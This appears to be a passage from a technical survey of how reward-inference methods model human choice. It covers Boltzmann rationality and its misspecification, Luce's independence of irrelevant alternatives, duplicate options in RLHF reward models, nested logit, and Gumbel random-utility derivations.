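The ε-greedy agent that chose options worth 2, 1 and 0 about 67%, 17% and 17% of the time illustrates the Boltzmann row. An observer who assumes softmax with β = 1 infers that the best option is worth log 4, or about 1.39, more than each of the others, and that the other two are equally good. The observer correctly identifies the best option, but if it becomes unavailable, they will have no reason to prefer the option worth 1 to the one worth 0.

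The causal-entropy model is less robust because its agents value having a choice. Suppose a person can take a sure payoff of 0.9 or enter a room and choose between payoffs of 1 and 0. If they follow a softmax over ordinary Q-values with β = 1, they enter 52.5% of the time and then take the better payoff 73% of the time. The sure payoff therefore has probability 47.5%, and the payoff of 1 has probability 38.4%. An observer who assumes causal entropy takes the log of the ratio of these probabilities and concludes that the sure payoff is better by 0.21, although it is worse by 0.1. The observer has attributed the person's entry to the entropy bonus, when they entered because of the payoff of 1.

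None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the looser standard. Skalse and Abate expected that if these were nearly right, the inferred reward would be too, but they could not test this with their definition of equivalence, which counts any difference as an error, however small.

### Why their later results are more pessimistic

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the yes-or-no standard with a distance. They remove the parts of each reward function that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, scale what remains to length 1, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank policies identically and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs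 are close to 0.5. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward function instead of the other does little harm.

A wrong β still causes no error on this measure, but a small error in the policy can cause a large one. At β = 1, a person who values A at 0.01 and B at 0 chooses A 50.25% of the time. If the values were reversed, they would choose A 49.75% of the time, so a discrepancy of half a percentage point is enough to produce the opposite reward function, at the maximum distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that the same can happen in any behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward.

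An observer cannot avoid the problem by considering only reward functions of a reasonable size, because potential shaping can make a reward function arbitrarily large without affecting behaviour. A reward function enlarged this way may still give the agent almost no reason to prefer one action to another.

Shaping also explains the sensitivity to the discount factor. Suppose a walker can go straight home or take a detour with two legs. Adding 90 to the reward for the first leg and subtracting 100 from the reward for the second makes no difference to a walker with a discount factor of 0.9, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. An observer who uses 0.91 values the same change at 90 − 91 = −1. If both changes are 100 times larger, the discrepancy grows to −100, enough to outweigh everything else in the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any error in the discount factor or in the transition probabilities,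 there is some true reward function for which the observer infers a reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one.

Skalse and Abate show that a nearly correct model gives no guarantee by itself. Their results are worst cases over all possible reward functions, including some that few people could have, such as one that assigns 9,000 to the first half of a walk and −10,000 to the second. They acknowledge that restricting the reward functions under consideration may avoid some of the negative results, provided that the true one remains among them.

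Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, partly because they measure error differently. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters θ, and error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real policy and the assumed one.

For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, one can construct a demonstrator who is as close as desired to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half its largest possible value. The construction is contrived, since it changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the recorded actions.

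To exclude such cases, Hong and colleagues assume that both the real and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. They then prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the policies,

where c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve as θ changes. The constant can weaken the guarantee considerably. For a softmax choice between two options whose values differ by at most 3, with β = 1, c is about 0.045 and 2/c is about 44. A divergence of only 0.01 then permits a squared error of 0.44, which is an error of 0.67 in the difference between the values.

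The optimistic and pessimistic theorems are compatible. The parameters 0.01 and −0.01 have a squared distance of 0.0004. Hong and colleagues count this as a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate count the two parameters as exact opposites. If the observer only has to choose between the two options, the person loses almost no reward from a mistake this small. The loss is far larger if the observer rescales the reward or applies it where the stakes are higher.

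### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) simulated people with known rewards. They created each bias by altering one part of the Bellman equation. For instance, shortening the planning horizon made an agent myopic, and distorting the transition probabilities made it overestimate its control over events. An observer then used exact Bayesian inference to learn the agents' rewards in 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions.

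When the observer knew the exact bias, the bias often made the reward easier to infer. With 30 observed steps, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, at some strength, made behaviour more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour.

A simulation of a driver merging into traffic shows why. The driver had one of four reward functions. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, they all merged in much the same way, and the observer gave the true reward function a geometric mean probability of 25%, no better than guessing at random. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, and the mean rose to 50%.

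The observer could benefit from a bias only by modelling it. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that assumed every agent was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. Its inferences were much worse, and could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

Suppose a person looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further off. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger than the near one. Watching the person repeat the walk makes the observer more confident in this mistake, because the person's limited foresight biases the inference in the same direction each time. Random slips would tend to cancel out over many observations.

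Even an imperfect model of the bias could improve inference over the Boltzmann default. In many cases, inference improved substantially when the observer knew the type of bias but not its strength. It also improved when the observer confused two kinds of myopia, a short planning horizon and a low discount factor.

Hong and colleagues varied the size of the mismatch gradually. In three gridworlds, a simulated agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal whose value the observer had to infer. The agent's moves went astray 30% of the time. As the researchers made the agent more myopic, or made it underestimate that rate, the error in the inferred value grew with the divergence between the assumed and actual policies, without a sudden jump.

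Hong and colleagues found the same pattern with human data from Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played it, and many crashed before moving far enough sideways because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the observer's model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell.

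The result is encouraging about small errors, but the tasks were easy. In each one, the observer had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so the large offsetting rewards behind Skalse and Abate's negative results could not arise. An observer who must learn a separate reward for every state can go wrong in many more ways.

### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

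Ghosal and colleagues studied a simpler error, a wrong value of β. Many researchers set β to 1 for every kind of feedback, but Ghosal and colleagues estimated it separately for each kind. In a calibration phase, they gave the person a known reward function to pursue, recorded the feedback, and chose the β that made that feedback most probable.

In the gridworld simulations, they fitted β to five pieces of feedback for each of four calibration rewards, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward. They tested three types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons and stopping the robot. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β gave significantly lower regret than the default of 1 and performed about as well as the true β. They also report that fitting β helps when people have systematic biases, both in simulations and in a user study.

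Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a choice is worse than the best option by d, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−βd). For a mistake with d = 2, this limit is 14% at β = 1 but 0.005% at β = 5, so an observer who assumes β = 5 will nearly rule out the true reward after one such mistake. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any β, and an observer who assumes too low a value is merely less confident.

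This result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β is harmless, because the theorem assumes an observer with unlimited data who can make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. In these experiments, the observer had five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate reward functions, so β also determined how much weight each choice received.

The best kind of feedback to request also depends on β. Comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are very noisy, but less informative when people are more reliable. A robot that overestimates β may therefore request the wrong kind of feedback and also misinterpret it.

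### Options the person never considered

An observer can know exactly how someone chooses and still be wrong about which options they had. The tray-carrying robot makes this mistake if its owner could not have steered it, in which case it should have stayed at 50%.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

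To see how much such errors matter, they simulated people who demonstrated routes across four gridworlds containing lava. Each person chose the best route from one set, and the robot inferred the reward assuming they had chosen from another. Regret here is the value the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the correct set, so it can be negative. Each of the following situations had 24 trials.

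| Was the best route available to the person? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | Has all the person's routes and some extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Has all the person's routes and some extra ones | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every situation, since the robot's mistaken belief often led it to the same route anyway. The mean of 2.059 comes largely from a few disasters, the worst with a regret of 24.7. They happen when the person has only poor routes and picks the least bad one, but the routes the robot assumes were available include nothing worse. The robot then infers that the person chose the worst route on purpose and wants long journeys through lava.

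The 0.04 and −0.04 cancel because swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret if the person would choose the same route from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is then zero when both orders are equally likely.

They suggest that a robot should assume a large set, because this makes the disastrous case less likely, but a large set isn't always safe. In a further experiment, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also allowed for one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. When the person crossed the lava, the robot inferred that they had rejected the safer route, and its regret was 0.666.

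### Weaker and more flexible assumptions

One remedy is to learn people's biases from data. According to Hong and colleagues, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes doing this with demonstrations from many similar tasks, but concludes that it is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues add that the benefit over a Boltzmann model was very limited, which the 2019 paper attributes to its neural network being less reliable than exact planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof explains why some prior knowledge is necessary. They consider it promising to have the learned planner start out noisily rational and then adapt to the observed behaviour. But this starting point has to be close enough to the truth to rule out the absurd explanations.

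A more modest change is to let β vary from state to state, since a person may choose insurance carefully and biscuits carelessly. This makes the model more realistic but reduces what the observer can learn. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 88% of the time in one state and 73% of the time in another. With a constant β of 1, the differences in value are 2 and 1. If β can vary, both differences may be 1, with the person twice as careful in the first state. The ambiguity between β and the scale of rewards then arises separately in every state, rather than once for the whole reward function.

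If a person's β varies between states but always multiplies ordinary optimal Q-values, the best action remains the most likely one in every state. Skalse and Abate's theorems then imply that an observer who wrongly assumes a constant β will still find the correct optimal policies, but may rank the other policies wrongly. To correct that ranking, the observer needs separate evidence about β in each state, perhaps from calibration tasks like those of Ghosal and colleagues.

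The observer can also drop exact choice probabilities and assume only that the value of the person's policy is within ε of the best policy's. This gives a set of feasible reward functions rather than a single estimate. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so each alternative policy adds one linear inequality that the rewards must satisfy.

Suppose the person who drinks tea on eight mornings out of ten and coffee on the other two loses at most 0.2 in value per morning, on average, by not always choosing the better drink. If tea is better by d, the average loss is 0.2d, so d is at most 1. If coffee is better by d, the average loss is 0.8d, so d is at most 0.25. The observer can conclude only that the value of tea minus the value of coffee lies between −0.25 and 1. This holds whether the coffee mornings come from softmax errors, a fixed rate of slips or a systematic bias.

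This generality leads to a much weaker conclusion. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives a best estimate of 1.39 in favour of tea, whereas the feasible set doesn't even establish that the person prefers tea. The observer must also choose ε. If it is too small, the set excludes the true reward function, and if it is too large, the set excludes very little. But the set can still guide a decision. Serving this person tea would leave them at most 0.25 worse off than serving coffee, while serving coffee could leave them as much as 1 worse off than serving tea.

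## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The softmax formula's precise estimates are useful only if there is reason to believe the formula. The oldest reason comes from Luce's 1959 monograph, which starts from a condition on how choices change when the set of available options changes.

### Luce's axiom and theorem

The condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Write P(a|A) for the probability of choosing a from the menu A. For any two menus A and B that both contain a and b, IIA requires

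P(a|A) / P(b|A) = P(a|B) / P(b|B).

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, a diner who orders soup twice as often as salad when those are the only options must keep that ratio when the kitchen adds a pie. If the diner then orders pie 40% of the time, they order soup 40% of the time and salad 20%. Adding the pie must therefore reduce the shares of soup and salad by the same proportion.

Luce's theorem turns this into a rule for every menu. Assume that each option always has some chance. Pick a reference option r, and let the weight V(x) be the odds of x against r when the agent can choose only between those two. In a menu of x, y and r, IIA keeps the odds of x against r at V(x) and those of y against r at V(y), so the ratio of x to y is V(x)/V(y). By IIA again, this ratio holds in every menu that contains x and y, with or without r. Since probabilities add up to one,

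P(x|A) = V(x) / Σ_y V(y),

where the sum runs over the menu. With salad as the reference, the diner's weights are 1 for salad, 2 for soup and 2 for pie. Conversely, any set of positive weights satisfies IIA, because the sum cancels when one probability is divided by another.

### From a weight to an exponential

The theorem does not involve value, so IIA supports the exponential form no better than many others, as Breitmoser (2018) points out in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 are the exponentials of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, and also the squares of 2, 1.41 and 1. For any increasing function g whose range includes every positive number, one can find numbers v(x) with g(v(x)) = V(x) and describe the agent as choosing in proportion to g(v). In the exponential version, v is the logarithm of the weight. It need not be the option's value to the agent, which is what inverse reinforcement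 learning tries to infer.

If three options have true values of 4, 2 and 1, an agent that chooses in proportion to value picks them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time. A softmax agent with β = 1 picks them 84%, 11% and 4% of the time. Both agents satisfy IIA. Adding 100 to every value leaves the softmax agent's behaviour unchanged but makes the proportional agent choose almost uniformly at random.

Breitmoser finds the same gap in McFadden's derivation of multinomial logit. One of McFadden's axioms sets the log-odds between two options equal to the difference in their utilities. This is already the softmax formula for two options, and IIA only extends it to larger menus.

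A less direct assumption also closes the gap. Let the ratio of two probabilities depend only on the difference in value, through some unknown function ψ:

P(a) / P(b) = ψ(Q(a) − Q(b)).

Now take three options, with a better than b by x and b better than c by y. The ratio of a to c is the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so

ψ(x)ψ(y) = ψ(x + y).

If one unit of value triples the odds, two units must multiply them by 9 and three units by 27. Half a unit must multiply them by √3, because two half-units make a whole one. The same reasoning determines ψ at every fraction. Pitis adds monotonicity, the condition that a better option always has a higher probability. This makes ψ increasing, so its values at the fractions determine its values everywhere between them, and ψ(x) = exp(βx) with β positive. In this example β is log 3, about 1.10.

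The argument for softmax relies mainly on the assumption that only differences in value matter. Pitis defends this assumption using expected-utility theory, where the zero of the value scale is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius, so ratios of values are meaningless. But the unit of the scale is also arbitrary, and softmax accounts for that with a parameter, β, whose size depends on the unit. A rule based on ratios could likewise include a parameter for the zero point, so the arbitrary scale makes the difference condition natural but not necessary.

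Breitmoser breaks the assumption into smaller parts. Four conditions, each of which says that some change makes no difference to choice, together give softmax.

| Condition | What makes no difference |
|---|---|
| IIA | Adding or removing other options, for the ratio of two probabilities |
| Translation invariance | Adding the same amount to every value |
| Presentation independence | An option's label, position or colour, if its value stays the same |
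| Context independence | Changing the values of third options |

IIA differs from context independence in that the menu changes while every option keeps its value, rather than the other options becoming better or worse. The theorem also requires that every option has a positive probability of being chosen and that the set of choice problems is rich enough.

Without presentation independence, the weight on option x becomes exp(λu(x) + w(x)), where u is the true utility, λ plays the part of β, and w measures how much the option stands out. Breitmoser, who thinks experiments contradict the last two conditions more often than the first two, also weakens context independence and requires that rescaling the utilities leave choice probabilities unchanged. This gives contextual logit, which divides each utility by the range of utilities in the situation. With λ = 2, an agent choosing between options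 worth 2 and 0 takes the better one 88% of the time if utilities in that situation span 2, but 55% of the time if they span 20.

The four conditions do not guarantee that λ is positive, so ruling out an agent that reliably favours worse options requires a separate assumption, such as Pitis's monotonicity.

In *Axiomatic Tests for the Boltzmann Distribution*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020) derive the exponential form from how choices respond to temperature instead of value. Their main condition is that the odds at inverse temperature s + t stay within a fixed distance of the product of the odds at s and the odds at t. This suits an experimenter who can control the noise, for instance by varying how much time people have to decide. However, the condition does not tie the exponent to true value, because an agent that chooses in proportion to u^β also passes the test, with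 log u where value should be.

### Why two options are not enough

Deriving the functional equation requires a third option. With only two, IIA imposes no constraint, and the probability of choosing an option can be any increasing function of its value minus the other's, provided the two probabilities add up to one. Thurstone's model, which uses a normal distribution, is then as acceptable as the Bradley–Terry model.

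The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models nearly agree when the difference in quality is small but diverge when it is large. Suppose five essays are ranked so that each beats the next 75% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, each step down the ranking multiplies the odds by 3, so the first essay beats the third with odds of 9 to 1 and the fifth with odds of 81 to 1. Under Thurstone's model, the odds are about 10 to 1 and 286 to 1.

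Pairwise comparisons can still support the exponential form, but through a different condition. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (2024) notes that classical derivations for binary choice rest on Luce's product rule, which requires the odds of a against b, times the odds of b against c, to equal the odds of a against c. The rule links three separate pairs just as IIA links three options on one menu, and combined with the difference condition it leads to the same equation for ψ. Unlike IIA, it constrains pairwise data, so the essay judgements could refute it.

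Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on pairwise comparisons, so IIA alone cannot justify its use of Bradley–Terry, as Pitis acknowledges. For a consistent set of judgements, the choice of curve affects how much higher one response's reward is than another's, but not which is higher. The size of the difference matters when training balances the reward against something else, such as a penalty for departing from the original model.

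### How rival rules behave when the menu grows

Several well-known rules for imperfect choice fail IIA. In each row of this table, one option starts out three times as likely as the other.

| Rule | The two options | Option added | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1.10 | Worth 1 and 0 | Any | 3 | 3 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.5 | Worth 1 and 0 | Worth 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sparsemax | Worth 1 and 0.5 | Worth 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
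| Thompson sampling | a and b, of uncertain value | c, worth 3 | 3 | 2 |

The ε-greedy agent favours only the best option. If a better option is added to a choice between options worth 1 and 0, the agent no longer favours the option worth 1 over the option worth 0, and picks either one only when it explores at random.

Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every value, replaces negative results with zero, and chooses the amount so that the results add up to one. It can therefore give an option zero probability. If the added option is worth 1 instead of 0.5, the option worth 0.5 falls from 25% to zero. Zeros alone can be consistent with the spirit of Luce's model, and Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* describes a growing literature that extends the model to allow them. But sparsemax also changes the ratio between options that keep nonzero probabilities. It comes from replacing the usual entropy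 in the entropy bonus with another member of a family called Tsallis entropies. Pitis tested this family numerically by fixing the values of two options at 1 and 0 and drawing the values of the others at random 500 times. Only the usual entropy kept the ratio between the two fixed options' probabilities constant.

In Thompson sampling, an agent that is still learning draws one possible value for each option from its beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. In Pitis's example, option a is worth 2 or 5 and option b is worth 0 or 4. Each option's two values are equally likely, and the values of a and b are independent.

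| Draw for a | Draw for b | Choice from {a, b} | Choice from {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | a | c |
| 2 | 4 | b | b |
| 5 | 0 | a | a |
| 5 | 4 | a | a |

Option c wins only one draw, which a would otherwise have won, so the ratio of a's wins to b's falls from 3 to 2. If the draws were instead the options' values plus independent noise of the same shape, IIA would hold for three or more options only if the noise had a Gumbel distribution.

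This does not seem irrational, since the agent has consistent beliefs and acts on them, and c beats a exactly when a turns out badly. Failing IIA is therefore not a mistake in itself. Pitis can still defend the condition as convenient, because it lets a designer add or remove actions without changing the agent's relative preferences among the rest. That is an advantage if the actions are unrelated, but a liability otherwise.

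### Duplicate options

Gérard Debreu made the classic objection in 1960. His example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and two performances of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors, but the version with buses is better known. Blavatskyy (2023) describes a traveller who chooses between a car and a blue bus, until a red bus appears that is identical in every way that matters. The chance of taking the car should stay the same, while the chance of taking the blue bus should halve.

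If the traveller initially chose the car and the blue bus with probability 50% each, the sensible prediction after adding a red bus is 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. This doubles the ratio of the car's probability to the blue bus's, which IIA forbids. Luce's rule instead predicts a third each, so the car's share would fall even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour.

Whether a probability of one third for each option is absurd depends on where the randomness comes from. If some travellers like driving and others don't, a second bus gives the drivers no reason to switch. But someone who presses one of three ticket-machine buttons at random, two of them for buses, will choose a bus two-thirds of the time. IIA suits errors that affect each option separately, but it fails when the randomness reflects uncertainty or disagreement about something that several options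 share.

Pitis gives a modern version in which a language model chooses among eleven responses of equal value, ten of them paraphrases of one answer. Softmax gives each response a probability of one-eleventh, so the distinct answer gets 9% and the paraphrased answer gets 91%. Raising β doesn't change this, because the values are equal. At β = 1, the distinct answer's value would have to exceed that of each paraphrase by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for it to be as likely as the ten paraphrases combined.

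The objection also applies to Ziebart and colleagues' road map. If the two routes that share an opening stretch diverge only for the last hundred metres, they are nearly the same route, and giving the separate route half the probability looks more sensible than giving each route a third.

### Duplicates in learned reward models

When an observer uses softmax to model people's choices, duplicate options can reverse the order of the inferred rewards. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine that 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another. Shown two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, people choose them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. A softmax model fits these frequencies only if the less popular kind has a higher reward, by log(4/3), or about 0.29. Fitted to pairs with one message of each kind, it would correctly give the popular kind the higher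 reward, by 0.41. The error grows if the messages come from a language model that already produces mostly the popular kind, because more of them then divide the same 60% of choices.

An experiment with real language models reproduced the failure. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones, and simulated annotators preferred a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than guessing, because the three GPT-4 answers split the 70% and got about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The experiment used one prompt and no human judges, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either.

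Comparing messages only in pairs does not prevent the problems caused by independence of irrelevant alternatives in methods that use a language model's own log-probability for a message as its reward. If there are two kinds of message, and 60% of people prefer any message of the first kind to any of the second, such a method makes each message of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each of the second. The first kind then gets 60% of the total probability if there are ten messages of each kind, but 13% if there are ten of the first and a hundred of the second. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

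The standard method, which fits a separate reward model to pairs, largely escapes these failures, but Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-duplicates can change its results when annotators disagree. If every pair is compared equally often, the method (with a standard penalty on large rewards) ranks responses by their average win rate, which duplicates can shift. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. A then averages 60% and B 57.5%. If a copy of C is added, A still averages 60%, but B rises to 63% and overtakes A because its win rate against C now counts twice. No single Bradley–Terry agent could produce these win rates, since they break the product rule, but a mixed population can.

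Procaccia and colleagues also trained reward models on descriptions of Paris, with simulated annotators who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. They built the example to show that the problem can occur and make no claim about how common it is.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a similar reversal as a violation of IIA, but uses the term in its voting-theory sense, which requires that a group's ranking of two options not depend on a third. Luce's condition concerns the ratio of one agent's choice probabilities. The reward model in the example with A, B and C satisfies Luce's condition by construction, but the ranking it learns violates the voting condition.

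### Continuous actions and robot movements

When an agent chooses a speed or a steering angle, every option has infinitely many near-duplicates. The softmax formula then gives a probability density, and the resulting probabilities depend on which variable describes the actions. Suppose a robot must cut a square tile with sides of up to one metre, and every size is equally good. If its designer describes the action by side length, the robot cuts a tile with sides under half a metre 50% of the time. If the designer uses area instead, the robot cuts such a tile only 25% of the time, because those tiles have areas below 0.25 square metres, a quarter of the full range.

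The values are the same in both cases. Pitis accepts that the measure is an extra modelling choice, which IIA does not settle. Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm with an entropy bonus, takes its measure from the coordinates in which its designers describe the actions. An observer who picks the wrong measure will infer preferences that the agent doesn't have. For example, if a robot chooses evenly among side lengths, an observer who measures tiles by area would conclude that it prefers small tiles.

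Bobu and colleagues tested the duplicate problem on people choosing routes. One group saw two equally long routes around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, and 47.5% of those who chose between them went left. Another group saw the same routes plus two more on the right. Based on the first group's choices, softmax predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. With 37 people in the second group, the 41% could easily be off by 15 percentage points, but the 18-point gap is still large enough to reject the softmax prediction.

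The same effect distorts what a robot learns from a demonstration. If many possible movements resemble the one a person shows it, softmax makes the demonstration look improbable under any reward, so the robot learns too little from it. The robot learns too much from an unusual movement. It cannot sum over all the movements of an arm with seven joints, so it uses a sample, which determines how many near-duplicates the demonstration competes with. Twelve people showed such an arm how to keep a coffee mug away from a laptop. With samples of 10, 30 and 100 movements, the conclusions of softmax inference varied with the sample more than those of Bobu and colleagues' alternative model. The difference had disappeared at 300.

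### Replies to the objection

Every remedy needs to know which options resemble one another, and their values do not contain that information.

The simplest reply is to redefine the options. The traveller chooses between car and bus, and the colour of the bus is a detail to settle afterwards. IIA then holds for the real alternatives, but it loses much of its content, since one can explain away any violation by deciding that two of the options were really one. It may also be unclear whether two options should count as one. For example, a red bus that leaves ten minutes later is partly a new option. The attribute rule, which Bobu and colleagues take from earlier work in economics, makes the idea more systematic, although someone still has to list the attributes. The agent first picks an attribute, such as being a bus, in proportion to its weight, and then picks among the options that have it.

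Nested logit, which McFadden introduced in the 1970s, keeps the original options but sorts them into groups called nests. Within nest N_k, the agent follows softmax with its own inverse temperature β_k. It chooses the nest itself with probability

P(N_k) ∝ exp(μ × (1/β_k) log Σ_a exp(β_k Q(a))),

where the sum runs over the options in the nest and μ sets how strongly the agent favours better nests. If μ equals every β_k, this is ordinary softmax. If μ is smaller, options in the same nest compete mainly with one another.

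If one nest contains the ten paraphrases and another contains the distinct answer, with all values at zero, the first nest has a weight of 10^(μ/β_k) and the second a weight of 1. With μ = β_k = 1, the distinct answer has the familiar 9% probability. With μ still at 1, its probability is 44% when β_k = 10 and approaches 50% as β_k grows.

Nested logit keeps IIA inside each nest but no longer has a single β, and the modeller has to choose the nests in advance. Options that belong partly to two nests need a further extension, cross-nested logit. The formula also ties similarity to precision, so treating the paraphrases almost as one answer requires assuming that the agent is ten times as sensitive to differences in value among the paraphrases as between the two answers. That assumption is reasonable for a passenger who sees at once which of two buses is cleaner, but not for a reader who can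 barely tell the paraphrases apart. Models in which learning takes effort offer another way to discount duplicates, because their agents take similarity into account when deciding what to learn.

A third approach drops the groups and discounts each option according to how crowded its neighbourhood is. Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS, gives a trajectory ξ the probability

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ, ξ′),

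where s measures how similar two trajectories are. If the three right-hand routes count as identical to one another and unlike the left-hand one, each has its weight divided by three, and the prediction for going left stays at 47.5%. The observed 41% is statistically compatible with that.

LESS needs a list of features to compare and a bandwidth, which sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. Each trajectory resembles only itself if the bandwidth is tiny, and all of them resemble each other equally if it is huge. In both cases the divisors are equal and LESS reduces to softmax, so its predictions differ from softmax's only at bandwidths in between. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth automatically from the spread of the trajectories, rather than from how people perceive them. In their simulations, whichever model the demonstrator followed was better at recovering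 rewards.

Procaccia and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models. They weight each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other in the data, so a near-duplicate takes most of its weight from the original. With these weights, the rewards in the Paris experiment barely changed when they added the duplicates. Their proof assumes that every annotator values nearby responses similarly. This assumption could easily fail if distance is based on wording, since "take both pills" and "take both pills never" differ by a single word.

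## Random utility and Gumbel noise

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) restricts an agent's choices but does not explain why they vary. Economists usually explain the variation with a random utility model. An option a is worth Q(a) + ε(a) to the agent, who always takes the option with the highest total and so never makes a mistake. The observer knows or can estimate Q(a), but only the agent sees ε(a), a shock that changes from one occasion to the next.

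Suppose a commuter values the train at 2, the bus at 1 and walking at 0. One morning she has a long phone call to make, which adds 3 to the value of walking, so she walks. To an observer who doesn't know about the call, she seems to have chosen her worst option.

### From Gumbel shocks to softmax

How often she walks depends on the distribution of the shocks. Her choices follow softmax exactly if the shocks are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution,

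P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx)),

which has a single peak and a longer tail on the right. Its standard deviation is about 1.28/β, so a higher β means smaller shocks.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits the proof to Holman and Marley. A Gumbel shock has the same distribution as −(1/β) log T, where T is an exponentially distributed waiting time with a mean of 1. Therefore

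Q(a) + ε(a) = (1/β) log(exp(βQ(a)) / T(a)),

and the option with the highest total is the one with the shortest T(a)/exp(βQ(a)). Imagine that each option has an alarm clock that rings at random, on average exp(βQ(a)) times a minute, and that the commuter takes the option whose clock rings first. At β = 1, the three clocks ring 7.39, 2.72 and 1 times a minute, or 11.11 times in total. The first ring comes from the train's clock with probability 7.39/11.11, or 67%, which is the softmax probability.

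Yellott himself proved the converse for shocks that are independent and identically distributed and that give every option some chance of being chosen. If choices among three or more options obey IIA whatever the options' values, these shocks must be Gumbel.

With exponentially distributed shocks, adding a third option changes the odds between the first two, which violates IIA. An agent choosing between options worth 0.69 and 0 takes the better one 75% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1. After adding a second option worth 0, IIA requires shares of 60%, 20% and 20%. The exponential shocks give 58.3%, 20.8% and 20.8%, and the odds fall to 2.8 to 1. The violation is small, and an experimenter would need about 3,500 choices for it to reach two standard errors.

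The converse fails if we only observe choices between two options. The shocks affect such a choice only through their difference, and Yellott shows that for some other distributions this difference has exactly the same distribution as it does for the Gumbel. The converse also fails if the shocks aren't independent. If fine weather makes every way of travelling better by the same amount, the commuter's choices don't change, so an observer can't learn anything about the distribution of that shared shock.

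### Is there a reason to expect Gumbel shocks?

A shock that is the sum of many small influences tends towards a normal distribution, whereas the Gumbel distribution is one of three possible limits for the largest of many independent draws, after suitable rescaling.

Gumbel noise could be plausible when each option contains many others. Someone choosing between restaurants may really be comparing the best dish at each, and if the appeal of the dishes has a roughly exponential upper tail, the appeal of the best dish at a large restaurant roughly follows a Gumbel distribution. But a restaurant with ten times as many dishes gains log(10)/β, or about 2.3/β, in value, which is reasonable if the dishes differ but absurd if they are near-duplicates. If the appeal of the dishes is instead normally distributed, the maximum still approaches a Gumbel shape, but its spread shrinks as the number of dishes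 grows, so β would depend on that number.

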